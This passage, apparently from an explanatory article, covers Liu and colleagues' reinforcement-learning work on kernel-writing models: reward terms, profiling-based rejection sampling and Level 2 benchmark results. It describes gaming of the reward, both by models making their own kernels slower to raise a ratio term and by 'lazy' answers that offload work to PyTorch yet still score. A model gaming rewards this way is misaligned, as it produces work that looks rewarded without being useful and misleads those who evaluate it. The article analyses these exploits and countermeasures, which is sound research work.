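The new term reverses the order, which helps a model that needs practice on convolutions but also lets an answer slower than PyTorch earn more than a faster one.

A model could raise its ratio by making its own kernels slower, but this would usually lower its total reward. Liu and colleagues argue that speed dominates because the ratio can't exceed 1, and the algebra mostly supports them. If the reference takes R milliseconds, the custom kernels take g and the remaining PyTorch operations take r, the speedup and the ratio add up to (R + g) ÷ (r + g). As long as r is smaller than R, this total falls as g grows. The exception is above 3x, where the speedup term no longer changes, so a slightly slower kernel would slightly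 increase the total.

### Discarding lazy answers

A lazy answer still earns about 2 points under the new formula. Liu and colleagues therefore added profiling-based rejection sampling, which decides whether training uses an answer at all:

probability of keeping an answer = (profiling ratio − 0.3) ÷ 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1

Training discards any answer whose custom kernels take 30% of the GPU time or less, and keeps any answer where they take 40% or more. At 35%, an answer has a 50% chance of being kept. Custom kernels take 5% of the GPU time in the example's partly custom answer, so training would discard it. Discarding an answer only stops training from reinforcing it, whereas a penalty would also make similar answers less likely.

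Together, the two methods substantially raised the 1.2x share on Level 2, beyond what the stability fix achieved alone. A version with a hard cutoff at 30% also beat training without either method, but did worse than the gradual version.

The final results show how far this went:

| Model, on Level 2 | At least 1.0x | At least 1.2x | At least 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
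| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 7.4% |
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 13.1% |

The rise from 5.6% to 20.0% comes from the whole of reinforcement learning, not only the profiling methods. More than half of the 8B model's answers that matched PyTorch fell short of a 1.2x speedup. Some of these may be genuine kernels on tasks with little room for improvement, but the figures are not evidence that lazy optimisation disappeared.

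Liu and colleagues state in the abstract of their paper's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version that their 14B model outperforms GPT-5 on Level 2. They got this result by giving their own model extra turns to revise its code. Without the extra turns, GPT-5 is ahead at 1.2x, as the table shows.

Much of the gain also disappears when the baseline is `torch.compile`, which fuses many small operations automatically. Only 1.9% of the 14B model's Level 2 answers were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled reference, compared with 3.6% of GPT-5's. Training against a compiled baseline would reduce the reward for lazy kernels, but that baseline would be even harder to beat for a model just starting to write working kernels.
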